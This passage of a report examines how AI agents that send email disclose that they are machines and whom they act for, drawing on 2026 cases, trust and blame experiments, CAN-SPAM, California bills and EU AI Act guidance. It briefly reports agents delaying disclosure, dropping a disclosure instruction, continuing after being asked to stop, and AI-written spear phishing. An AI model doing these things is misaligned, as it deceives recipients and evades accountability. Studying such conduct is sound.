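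The kernel's rules also require an AI assistant that finds a bug to leave the result for a person to review, and the assistant "must never send anything itself". An agent that follows this rule will not write to a kernel maintainer on its own initiative, so no one has to decide how to sign such a message.

### Rules that pull against the defaults

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, also requires contributors to disclose AI assistance. But it forbids them to list an AI as co-author or credit one in an "assisted-by" line, according to an LWN report quoted on the Linux kernel mailing list. Claude Code's default co-author line would break this rule, so contributors have to turn it off and disclose the AI elsewhere. A Kubernetes commit without such a line may therefore still be AI-assisted and follow the rules.

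An agent called Morrow had been posting to the mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) Credentials Community Group, which works on digital identity, and readers realised only gradually that it was not a person. In an April 2026 message that Dalugoda (2026) reproduced, Steven Rowat recounted telling Morrow to identify itself as a bot at the start of every post and to avoid "I" and "my". Morrow did so in its next reply but later stopped, apparently because its software had condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction. A disclosure that depends on an instruction staying in the model's context can fail in this way, and the Codex co-author line has a similar weakness.

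Rowat argued that people instinctively treat any message written as "I" under a human name as coming from a living speaker, and trust it accordingly, but offered no experimental evidence. Juan Casanova, another member, gave a reason that does not depend on psychology, which is that humans can be held accountable because their identities are hard to throw away. An operator can abandon an agent's name, as the MJ Rathbun case suggested.

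Members proposed several kinds of label. Rowat wanted the agent to call itself "X-Morrow" from its first words and anyone quoting it to keep the prefix. Ma (2026), in *LLMs and Agents usage in the CCG*, preferred an asterisk or emoji and included a list of ideas labeled as coming from a language model. One scheme used different symbols for a fully autonomous agent, a human-assisted one and one acting for somebody else. Regular members of a mailing list could learn such a code, but a stranger who receives one email would probably miss it.

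The same message contained a fuller sample signature, which described Morrow as an "autonomous agent for Moses Ma", gave a web address for checking this and limited the agent's role to advice. Readers would have known from "X-Morrow" that they were dealing with a machine, but they would have needed the signature to know whose it was.

### Whose mailbox the agent uses

The sender shown on an agent's email depends on whether the agent uses a person's account or has its own. An assistant connected to a user's existing account sends email under the user's name and address, as ChatGPT allegedly did when it wrote to the FBI, and replies go to the user's inbox. Any disclosure that an AI was involved has to be in the text of the message.

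A platform that supplies the mailbox may let the customer choose the name, as AgentMail does. The iLands agents wrote under their own names, and the AI Village agents wrote under model names.

The table sets these arrangements beside the code defaults, as they stood at various points in 2026.

| Product or rule | Name shown | Is AI disclosed? | Where a reply goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's computer | The developer | Not unless the developer enables it | The developer |
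| Claude Code | The developer, with the model as co-author | Yes, unless switched off | The developer, since the model's address is no-reply |
| Cursor in the editor | The developer, with a "Made-with" line | Yes, unless switched off | The developer |
| Cursor on Cursor's servers | Cursor Agent, with the user as co-author | Yes | The user |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | Copilot, with the person who set the task as co-author | Yes | The person who set the task |
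| Linux kernel patch | The person who signs off | Expected, usually in the cover letter | The person who signs off |
| Email from a user's own account | The user | Only if the text mentions it | The user's inbox |
| AgentMail mailbox | Whatever the customer enters | Up to the customer | The agent's mailbox |
| iLands mailbox | The agent | Yes, in the published emails | The agent's mailbox |

Under nearly all the defaults for code, readers can trace the work to a person, even when the agent's name comes first. But a reply to an agent's own mailbox may reach only software.

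## Experiments on how a named sender changes trust and blame

The choice of a default signature matters to recipients only if the name changes what they believe or do. We found no experiment that compares people's reactions to the same unsolicited message under a vendor's name, an operator's name and an agent's name. Researchers have instead studied sales calls, lodging profiles, political outreach and invented accidents. Some of these experiments are large and carefully controlled, but applying their results to Ruth Hale's email always requires inference.

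### Disclosing that AI is involved

In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed its identity before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Calls became shorter and customers curter. Customers also considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed.

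The drop was smaller if the disclosure came late or the customer had used AI before. Sellers therefore have a commercial reason to delay disclosure, and the agent called Elif revealed that it was an AI only after Danjou had replied. The company in the experiment initiated the calls, just as agents initiate sales emails, so it is reasonable to infer that those emails would also get fewer replies if they disclosed the AI early. The size of the drop is unlikely to be the same, because the customers were contacted by phone and in 2019, when far fewer people had experience with AI.

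*AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) found a situation in which people trusted senders no less when they believed AI had written the text. Participants rated the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from their profiles, on a scale from 0 to 100. The hosts had written every profile themselves. In the first experiment, with 389 people after exclusions, one group believed this and the other believed that an AI system had written all the profiles. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.64.

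In the next two experiments, the researchers told participants that an AI system had written some profiles and the hosts had written others. This time, participants trusted a host less if they suspected AI had written the profile. In the third experiment, with 208 people, an AI label lowered a host's rating by about 4.4 points relative to a control group that believed humans had written all the profiles.

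An inbox holds mail from both people and machines, so an agent's message probably resembles the mixed case. The profiles are also a fair match for an email signed "Eastmere Tool Library" with an AI notice added, because a machine writes on behalf of a named party and that party loses trust. Both comparisons are inferences, and the effect on ordinary mail may be smaller. Participants had watched a video about the AI system, while real recipients may miss a notice altogether, as the Rascal employee who answered Valdris did. The researchers also excluded 115 of the 323 people recruited for the third experiment because of low-quality responses.

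*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 more recent experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, on people such as supervisors, subordinates and professors who disclosed using AI in their work. Disclosure lowered trust in the person who made it. The drops included 16% for professors who graded with AI, 18% for firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use and 20% for graphic designers, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

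Schilke and Reimann also found that the penalty was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology. It appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a legal duty to disclose would not necessarily remove it. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. If the same holds for email, an operator who leaves out the AI notice keeps the recipient's trust at first, but loses more of it if someone exposes the AI use than the notice would have lost.

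In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann later traced the loss of trust to a sequence of impressions. Disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, then made the person seem less committed, and finally made the work seem less authentic. These doubts resemble Sloan's complaint about customised emails that imply an effort nobody made.

The kind of message also matters. In two studies reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues asked 399 people to judge the senders of invented messages. A label showing that AI had helped with the writing made senders of thanks and apologies seem less warm, but it didn't have this effect for senders who boasted or blamed someone else. The researchers' explanation is that a labelled message gives less evidence of the sender's character, good or bad. Pike's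 anger at a machine's thank-you note fits this pattern, although the email he received had no human author whose warmth he could judge.

Political campaigning comes closer to unsolicited agent mail. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain about outreach on an issue that mattered to them. The descriptions varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether people would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people found AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their autonomy than human outreach. They were also more inclined to avoid future campaign contact, and they trusted the organisation behind it less. The sixth outcome measured, willingness to take part, did not show this consistent penalty.

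The loss of trust in the organisation suggests that people would trust Eastmere Tool Library less if it put its name on an agent's email. But participants evaluated the prospect of being contacted, not an actual message, and the experiment did not vary whether the organisation's name appeared. It therefore can't show whether Eastmere would do better by leaving its name off.

The amount of detail in a notice may also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a news experiment with 40 participants, only detailed disclosures of AI use lowered readers' trust. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of the shorter notices. If the result carries over to email, the combined signature might lower trust more than a bare "written by AI", although it gives Hale much more useful information.

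Operators may be poor judges of how recipients will react. Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,617 users of a dating platform about agents that would message their matches for them, in *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems*. They found that 40.7% were more willing to send messages through an agent than to receive them from one, while 2.1% felt the reverse. They estimated that if users were paired at random, only 4 to 13% of contacts would be between a sender willing to use an agent and a recipient willing to engage with it.

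The survey recorded stated preferences, and two of its authors work for Fleamily, a company in the field. Still, the same people answered both questions, so the gap does not come from comparing enthusiasts with sceptics. A dating match has at least shown some interest in the sender, so a stranger who gets an agent's sales pitch may be even less receptive.

### Whom people think they are dealing with

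Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, asked whether people who apply social rules to a computer are thinking of the computer itself or an unseen programmer. In the first of two studies, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told one group that they were dealing with computers and another that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The groups responded differently. If people already thought of the programmer, the second description should have changed nothing, so the result favours the view that they respond to the machine.

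This suggests that readers of agent mail may think only of "Nora" and not Eastmere Tool Library, or only of "Osier" and not Osier Labs, unless the message prompts them to think of the organization. The inference is uncertain because the software of 2000 was very different from an agent that sends emails pleading for work. Pike is also a counterexample, since he saw a model's name and directed his anger at "you people".

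Research on named or human-like assistants has had mixed results. Jakesch and colleagues cite an experiment by Edwards and colleagues in which otherwise identical human and bot accounts on Twitter seemed equally credible. They also cite work in which human-like features provoked strong negative reactions to bots. Some recipients of iLands mail reacted the same way.

Presenting an agent as human-like could also affect who gets blamed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Joo in which perceiving a mind in an AI led people to blame it more and hold the human less accountable. This would be a reason not to give an agent a human name such as "Nora Bell".

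Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found little sign of a link between the mental abilities people attribute to AI and how much they blame it. They asked people how far the AI systems they used could plan, control themselves or feel pain and pleasure, then compared the answers with how much fault the same people had assigned to an AI in two invented cases. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, and neither was clearly different from zero. The questions measured general beliefs about AI, so a human name on a particular email could still have an effect.

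### Whom people blame

Adding an AI to a conversation can reduce the blame a person receives. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), students chatted with a partner to agree on who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either cooperating or refusing to agree. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, an app that suggested AI-written replies. After failed conversations, students gave the partner 83.5% of the responsibility on WhatsApp but 64.0% on Allo. After successful ones, they gave the partner about the same share on WhatsApp (48.2%) and Allo (47.5%).

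The partner never used any of the suggested replies, so students gave the AI some of the blame for messages it hadn't written. They also trusted the uncooperative partner more on Allo, the opposite of the disclosure penalty. But each of the failed conditions had only 24 people, and the apps differed in more than the AI. The answer form listed the AI as a third party only for Allo users, and offering that option could itself have drawn blame away from the partner. With these reservations, an operator might be criticized less for a bad email if it carried an agent's name beside the operator's own.

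Carro and Lagnado studied how people assign blame for more serious harm, using scenarios in which an AI makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the scores did not have to add up to 100.

| What participants read | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
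| The user asks for money and the AI chooses to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The user asks for money, and a language model directs an "agentic tool" that hacks | 28.2 | 69.9 for the model, 79.3 for the tool |

The second row is closest to many of the published agent emails, in which the operator set a harmless goal, such as AI Village's "random acts of kindness", and the agent chose how to pursue it. This is again an inference, but if the pattern holds for unwanted email, recipients who know the operator's instructions may blame the agent more than the operator, though most recipients don't know them.

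Participants blamed the user much less when the AI was described in two parts (28.2, compared with 49.7). A message that names both "Osier" and "Nora" might similarly make Eastmere Tool Library seem less responsible. However, Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups they compared in separate rounds, and the groups' average ages were about 38 and 45, so the description may not account for the whole difference. Participants also read about the parts of a system rather than seeing two names at the foot of an email.

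In another of their experiments, adding the AI's developer to the story lowered ratings of the user when the user had set a harmless goal, but hardly changed ratings of the AI. A vendor's name could therefore draw blame away from the operator. But this developer had released the system without testing its security, and participants may have been reacting to that. The experiment can't show what happens when a message merely mentions a vendor that has done nothing wrong.

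Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the banks. The person received a blame score of about 94, compared with about 74 for an AI that made the same decision. A reader who thinks "Nora Bell" is a person might therefore judge an offensive email more harshly than a reader who knows Nora is an agent. The earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is mixed, though. People have blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, but in a farming scenario they blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

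Blaming the agent doesn't help a recipient if the agent can't compensate anyone. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people assign fault when they learn this. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a business's data, and to divide the fault among the victim, the user, the "deployer" and the AI. The user is the person who prompts the AI, which in agent mail is the operator. The deployer is the company that provides the system, and they treat it and the developer as one party.

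Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three participants had divided the fault identically: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One moved the AI's whole share to the deployer. Another split it among the other three parties in proportion to their existing shares. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

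Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. It happened in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, and in 40 of those the victim's share rose. Much of this was proportional rescaling, and by a stricter measure that allows for it, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers. The researchers do not insist that the deployer should absorb all the AI's blame. In agent mail, some of it can reasonably go to the user, who set the task, but shifting it to the victim is harder to justify.

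If an email is signed with an agent's name, recipients can blame the agent, which cannot pay or apologise. The juror experiment suggests that recipients who realise this will not reliably blame the company behind the agent instead. But the jurors read which companies and people were involved, whereas a recipient may see only one name. Recipients will probably often blame whoever is named, but the experiments did not test this. They also did not include the platform as a separate party. Carro and Lagnado include a developer and a user, and Nguyen and colleagues combine the developer with the deploying company, so neither study covers an arrangement like that of Osier Labs, Quillhost and Eastmere Tool Library.

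People may also separate blame from the duty to pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Lima and colleagues in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more. So a vendor's name on an email could encourage recipients to ask the vendor for compensation even if they mainly blame the operator.

### Trust and warranted trust

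Nearly all the disclosure experiments measure whether trust rises or falls, not whether the facts about the sender justify it. If a signature increases replies, it may be helping people recognise an honest charity or making a swindler look like one.

People can trust messages that don't deserve it, as phishing shows. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports that 54% of recipients clicked a link in emails that an AI system had researched and written for them. Human experts' emails did equally well, while ordinary control emails got 12%. The AI system earned recipients' trust through careful use of personal detail. A researcher who counted only clicks would rate the phishing emails the most successful, even though phishing is meant to deceive.

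A vendor's name could have a similar effect. If the email to Hale had ended with the name of an AI company she respected, she might have thought the company had checked the message or stood behind the charity. But even if the company had hosted the model, its staff would probably not have read the email. The same misunderstanding leads to misplaced blame, as when some readers held Anthropic responsible for the email to Pike.

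A famous vendor's name might not increase trust, because it also discloses that AI was involved, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that this alone would lower trust. That loss could cancel out any trust gained from the vendor's good reputation, and the name might help with some recipients and hurt with others.

According to a principle from communication research that Jakesch and colleagues describe, people rely more on information that is hard for the sender to manipulate. Anyone can write "I go to Cornell", but an email address at cornell.edu is harder to fake. By this standard, all four signatures on Hale's email are weak evidence. An operator's name becomes more useful, not just reassuring, if Hale can check it against something the operator controls, such as its established website.

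Disclosure lowered trust in the experiments of Luo and Jakesch, but it did not help people distinguish good senders from bad ones. Luo's chatbots sold as well as proficient workers unless they disclosed that they were chatbots. Jakesch's AI labels were false, so participants marked down hosts who had written their own profiles. A fall in trust can be an improvement if people had been trusting too much, but neither experiment shows this kind of improvement.

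### An experiment that would compare the names

Researchers could borrow from two existing designs, though neither compares the names of a vendor, an operator and an agent. In *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), either a person sends a message or that person's AI assistant sends it automatically. Participants take the role of the sender, the recipient or the person whose information the message shares, and say whether they would be comfortable with it. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), participants rate a text, learn how much of it AI wrote, and rate it again. Researchers could use this method to test late disclosures like Elif's.

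A direct test could use the email to Hale. Every participant would read the same request for tools, with the same notice that an AI system wrote it. The researchers would independently include or omit the vendor's name, the charity's name and a name for the agent, which gives eight possible signatures. Half of the participants who saw a vendor's name would see a famous one and half an unknown one. Everyone would see the notice because a model's name reveals that AI is involved, and without the notice the researchers couldn't tell a reaction to the vendor from a reaction to AI.

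Two more groups would see the signature "Eastmere Tool Library" or "Nora Bell" without a notice. Comparing each with the group that sees the same signature and a notice would link the results to the earlier disclosure experiments.

To measure warranted trust, researchers would send half of each group an honest email and the other half an imitation. The body and signature would be identical, but the imitation would come from a domain unrelated to the charity, and the charity's website would warn that the charity had sent no such request. The main result would be the difference in replies between the honest and imitation emails. If a signature raised replies to both equally, it would have increased trust without making that trust more warranted.

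Participants would first say whether they would reply and how much they trusted the message. They would then learn that the agent had kept writing after being asked to stop. Next, they would answer an open question about who was responsible and whom they would contact, before dividing 100 points of responsibility among the vendor, platform, operator, agent and recipient. Putting the open question first avoids the problem with Hohenstein and Jung's form, which may have prompted people to blame the AI. The researchers would also record whether each contact participants named could stop the agent, and whether participants remembered the name on the message.

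The AI label in Jakesch and colleagues' study moved ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. A new study should be able to detect a slightly smaller effect, say a fifth of a standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, or roughly 390 when *d* is 0.2.

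About 400 people for each of the ten signatures would therefore be enough, or 4,000 in all. Groups of that size would also be large enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in the share of people who chose a contact who could stop the agent, if the true shares were near 50%. The eight signatures with an AI notice would have 3,200 readers in total, enough to test whether naming the charity changes the effect of naming the vendor by a fifth of a standard deviation. Researchers would need to choose their main comparisons in advance, since ten groups allow 45 pairwise comparisons and a few would look significant by chance.

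People on an online panel read a test email more carefully than most people read their own inbox. A second stage could recruit volunteers who agree to receive some test messages among their normal mail over a month, without knowing which messages are tests or when they will arrive. Fewer people would notice the signature, and the effects would probably be smaller, but the results would apply more directly to someone like Hale.

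## What disclosure laws make a message say

Some laws require a message to disclose that a machine wrote it, others require it to name the sender, and very few require both. What Ruth Hale is entitled to know depends on where she lives and, in the United States, largely on whether the email is meant to sell her something.

### Notice that a machine is writing

If Hale lived in California, the closest law would be the state's bot law, which took effect in July 2019. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The purpose must also be to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses the bot avoids liability.

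The section bans one kind of deceit and makes disclosure a defence. Eastmere Tool Library wants a gift and is honest about why, so the section would allow even the signature "Nora Bell". An undeclared agent that accurately advertised a real product might also be lawful, because the content of its message would deceive nobody.

The law also seems unlikely to cover email. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) gives the existing definition of "online", which is limited to public-facing websites and applications. A private inbox doesn't fit that definition well. An account also counts as a "bot" under the law only if it is automated and a person is behind almost none of its activity. A mailbox that only Nora uses might qualify, but a Gmail account shared with an agent probably would not if its owner still writes much of the mail.

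A 2025 bill, AB 410 (California Legislature, *Bots*, 2025), would have removed most of these limits. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot at first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and never tried to mislead anyone about being a bot. The bill covered any bot that a reasonable person could take for a human, whatever the message was for. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation, so 300 undisclosed emails could have led to $300,000 in penalties if each email counted as one violation.

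The bill at first placed these duties on the bot itself. Amendments moved them to the person using the bot, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said was meant to clarify who would be liable. The bill's author also agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight. Eastmere's agent would still have been covered, because nobody read its email before it went out.

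The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a disclosure rule for all bots, including harmless ones, would serve no significant public interest and would violate the First Amendment. The committee thought both points debatable. Courts protect speech by machines because of the people behind it, and the committee argued that the link to those people weakens when a model generates the content on its own. It conceded that some bots follow a person's message so closely that the rule could affect that person's rights. On this reasoning, an operator who dictated an email would have a stronger objection than Eastmere, which typed in a one-line task.

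A duty to name the operator would also be difficult to impose because American law gives anonymous speech some protection. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. Commercial speech has weaker protection, which may help explain why the main federal rule on naming email senders covers only commercial mail.

A legislative committee held AB 410 on 29 August 2025. The two-year session ended a year later, and *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, does not list the bill among the significant AI measures that passed.

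One bill on that list, which covers customer-service chatbots, became law on 28 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) summarises the requirements. Large private businesses may not present these chatbots as human, and must disclose them if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also provide a human within 15 minutes of a request and post contact details on their websites. Penalties are up to $10,000.

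AB 1609 is unusual in giving people both a notice and a way to reach a human. But it would not help Hale, who is not a customer, and Eastmere is far too small to be covered. An April version, described in the California Assembly's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), covered only businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, would not help her either. It requires notice that a companion is artificial, and users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). But the law excludes chatbots used only for customer service or business purposes, as the law firm O'Melveny notes.

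Other states have also focused on commerce. A 2025 Maine law requires clear notice when a business uses a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human. Unlike California's bot law, it does not require proof of intent. Utah's general rule for consumer transactions, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI when the consumer clearly asks. Neither state's rule would cover a charity's request for old chisels, and neither requires the message to name the agent's operator.

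### The name of the sender

CAN-SPAM, the US law on commercial email, has required senders to identify themselves since 2004, but it does not require them to disclose that a machine wrote the message.

Most of CAN-SPAM's rules apply only when an email's primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. They clearly cover an email from an iLands agent selling a $20 research brief. They probably don't cover the thank-you note to Rob Pike, which offered nothing for sale and came from a non-profit's project. The ban on misleading header information also covers "transactional or relationship" messages, such as receipts, but a thank-you note to a stranger isn't one of those. AI Village could probably have left every name off that email without breaking CAN-SPAM. Eastmere's request for tools probably falls outside the law for the same reason.

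If a message is commercial, the next step is to identify who "initiated" it, meaning anyone who originated or transmitted it, or who paid or induced another person to do so. One message can have several initiators, and an agent's operator would probably be one, like someone who runs a bulk-mailing program.

Companies that merely carry mail are exempt only if "another person" identified the recipients or provided their addresses. Eastmere asked for people nearby who might have tools to spare, and Nora found Hale. If that request does not count as identifying Hale, Quillhost might be an initiator of a sales email sent the same way. A court could well reject this reading and treat Nora's search as Eastmere's own.

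The "sender" is an initiator whose own product, service or website the email promotes. For the research that Leo Ashford offered to Smith, the sender could be the user who created the agent, or iLands if the research counts as the platform's service.

The law then sets requirements for the message itself:

- The header information must not be materially misleading. A From line is acceptable on this score if it accurately identifies any person who initiated the message.
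- The subject line must not mislead the recipient about the contents.
- The email must make clear that it is an advertisement, unless the recipient has agreed to receive it.
- It must give the sender's valid postal address.
- It must explain how to refuse further mail. The opt-out mechanism has to work for at least 30 days after the email goes out, and the sender has ten business days to comply with a request.

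If a sales email came from "Osier", it would carry the name of a product whose maker probably hadn't initiated the email. A made-up name like "Nora Bell" may not be materially misleading if the domain clearly belongs to the sender. An operator who relies on replies for opt-outs also has to keep the agent's mailbox open. A sender who used AgentMail's setting to close an inbox at a chosen time could be in breach if the inbox closed too soon.

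The unsubscribe link that iLands added after the complaints meets only one of these requirements. The postal address could be more useful to someone with a complaint, who could use it to write to the sender without going through the agent. Only the Federal Trade Commission, certain other authorities and internet providers can enforce CAN-SPAM, so recipients cannot sue under it.

California requires more of automated phone calls. A live human voice must introduce the call before a recorded message plays, under an older rule summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The caller must state the nature of the call and give the name, address and telephone number of any business or organisation represented. The caller must also ask whether the recipient agrees to hear the recording, and disclose whether it uses an artificial voice.

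Someone who receives such a call learns who is behind it and whether the voice is artificial, and can refuse before the machine starts. The committee's summary does not limit the rule to sales calls. A similar rule for email would have required someone at Eastmere to contact Hale before Nora did, removing much of the reason for using an agent.

### The EU's rule on AI systems

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are told they are interacting with an AI system. The requirement does not apply when this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and some law enforcement systems are exempt. The duty does not depend on a sale or an intention to deceive, so it can apply to a charity's email or a thank-you note.

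An unsolicited email can count as an interaction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that an interaction need not be started by a human, can take place by email, and can include AI content that elicits a human response. But the system must be capable of a two-way exchange, so an agent that can send mail but not process replies might not be covered. An email that Eastmere's staff had properly reviewed and sent themselves would not be covered either, but merely giving staff the chance to review it would not exempt it.

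Whether Robin Sloan's customised emails require a notice therefore depends on the user's role. If an agent sends 500 of them from its user's account, the recipients should learn that they are dealing with AI. If the user reads each draft properly and sends it personally, Article 50(1) does not require a notice.

#### Who has to provide the notice

The duty falls on the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In the example, the provider is most likely Quillhost, which offers the agent to customers. Eastmere is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Other parts of Article 50 give deployers duties concerning emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest, but none of these applies to a private email asking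 for tools.

Osier Labs supplies only the model, and Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission merely encourages their makers to help with disclosure. But a vendor that offers a complete agent under its own name is a provider, so OpenAI would be one if ChatGPT sent email for a user in the EU. Transmitting other people's AI-generated messages does not by itself make a company a provider or a deployer.

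An operator can also be the provider. The guidelines give the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name. Someone who assembles an agent from open-source parts, as many OpenClaw users do, might be in the same position. An open-source licence does not remove the duty. Calling the project an experiment would not necessarily exempt the operator either, because the research exclusion covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. MJ Rathbun's operator was using general-purpose software to send contributions to real projects.

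One advantage of placing the duty on the provider is that Quillhost can build the notice into every agent it hosts. But Article 50(1) does not expressly require Eastmere to leave the notice in place. If Quillhost makes it an optional setting, as several coding tools do, a customer may switch it off. Quillhost would then have trouble showing that it had designed the system to inform people consistently.

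#### Paragraph 31 and the person behind the agent

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines bears most directly on signatures. It states that providers must design AI agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". Its reasons are transparency about where a message comes from, the delegation of authority, and accountability for the consequences. It lists managing correspondence among its examples of what agents do.

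The combined signature on Hale's email would meet this description. The signatures on the iLands emails would not if the person in question is the user, because they left the user out. It is less clear what an agent should write if no human directed it to make contact, as Kaixin Tang claimed of the emails to Jeff Sebo. Paragraph 31 assumes that the agent acts on someone's behalf but doesn't explain how to identify that person.

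The same difficulty arises when an agent could be acting for more than one party. If an agent rather than a publicist had written to Maggie Harrison Dupré, it could have been acting for Movchan Agency, its client RiseGuide, or both. The guidelines also don't specify whether a username is enough or whether the message must include contact details. The username "Maltrix" might identify the right person to iLands but be no help to the recipient.

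#### How a label has to look

Paragraph 36 gives the example of an email with an AI label at the top, which closely fits agent mail. Providers can choose another method, but people must get the information in a clear and distinguishable way no later than the first interaction, so Elif's disclosure to Danjou would have come too late.

Paragraph 38 lists techniques that are insufficient on their own, including hidden machine-readable marks, disclosures found only in terms and conditions or at a web address, vague words such as "assistant", and bare technical statements that a system uses large language models. A hidden header in Hale's email would therefore fail, as would a link to a page explaining that Nora is an AI.

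The position of the notice matters because one that people can easily overlook under normal conditions does not count. The guidelines do not rule out a signature at the foot of an email, but a busy reader can miss it, as Rascal's employee did, so a provider would be safer putting the notice in the first line.

Providers can rarely argue that a stranger should have guessed a message came from an AI. The European Commission limits the exception for obvious AI to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and rules it out where the audience may include vulnerable members of the public, such as elderly people. Hale's email would still need a notice even if it sounded oddly enthusiastic about her joinery.

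Some agents can also prove their identity with digital credentials, though this is optional. The guidelines mention digital wallets as one way to do it.

#### Does paragraph 31 go further than the Act?

The mention of the person on whose behalf an agent acts was added late. The European Commission's *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published on 8 May, had a shorter paragraph on agents that did not mention this person. If a provider could not tell whether an agent would interact with people, the draft called for instructing the agent to disclose itself wherever such contact was likely.

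The final version also made the rest of the paragraph stricter. Where contact with people is reasonably likely, providers should build disclosure into the agent's architecture as well as its instructions. An instruction alone can lapse, as Morrow's did on the W3C mailing list. When someone asks an AI system about its nature, the final text states that providers must ensure disclosure, while the draft only encouraged them to.

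Article 50(1) supports only half of paragraph 31. It requires that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI system, but it does not mention whoever is behind that system. Paragraph 35 of the guidelines, on what a notification must contain, refers only to the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, describes the duty in the same way.

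The Act can arguably be read more broadly. Its recitals, which explain its aims, refer to impersonation and fraud, and the notice is supposed to help people decide how far to trust an interaction. A bare AI notice does little to help Hale decide that, and the charity's name would help her more.

But a law's purpose is most useful for interpreting unclear words, and these words are fairly clear. Paragraph 31 therefore appears to add a requirement that the Article does not contain. If a provider were fined only because its agent disclosed that it was an AI but not whom it represented, the provider would have a good case on appeal.

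The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They may still affect what companies do. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that the guidelines are intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. A cautious provider might follow paragraph 31 to avoid a dispute.

On 20 July the European Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that they would apply only from their formal adoption, which would follow once all the translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted. They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November,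 according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026), a notice from a documentation centre at the University of Valencia. Article 50(1) itself had been binding since August.

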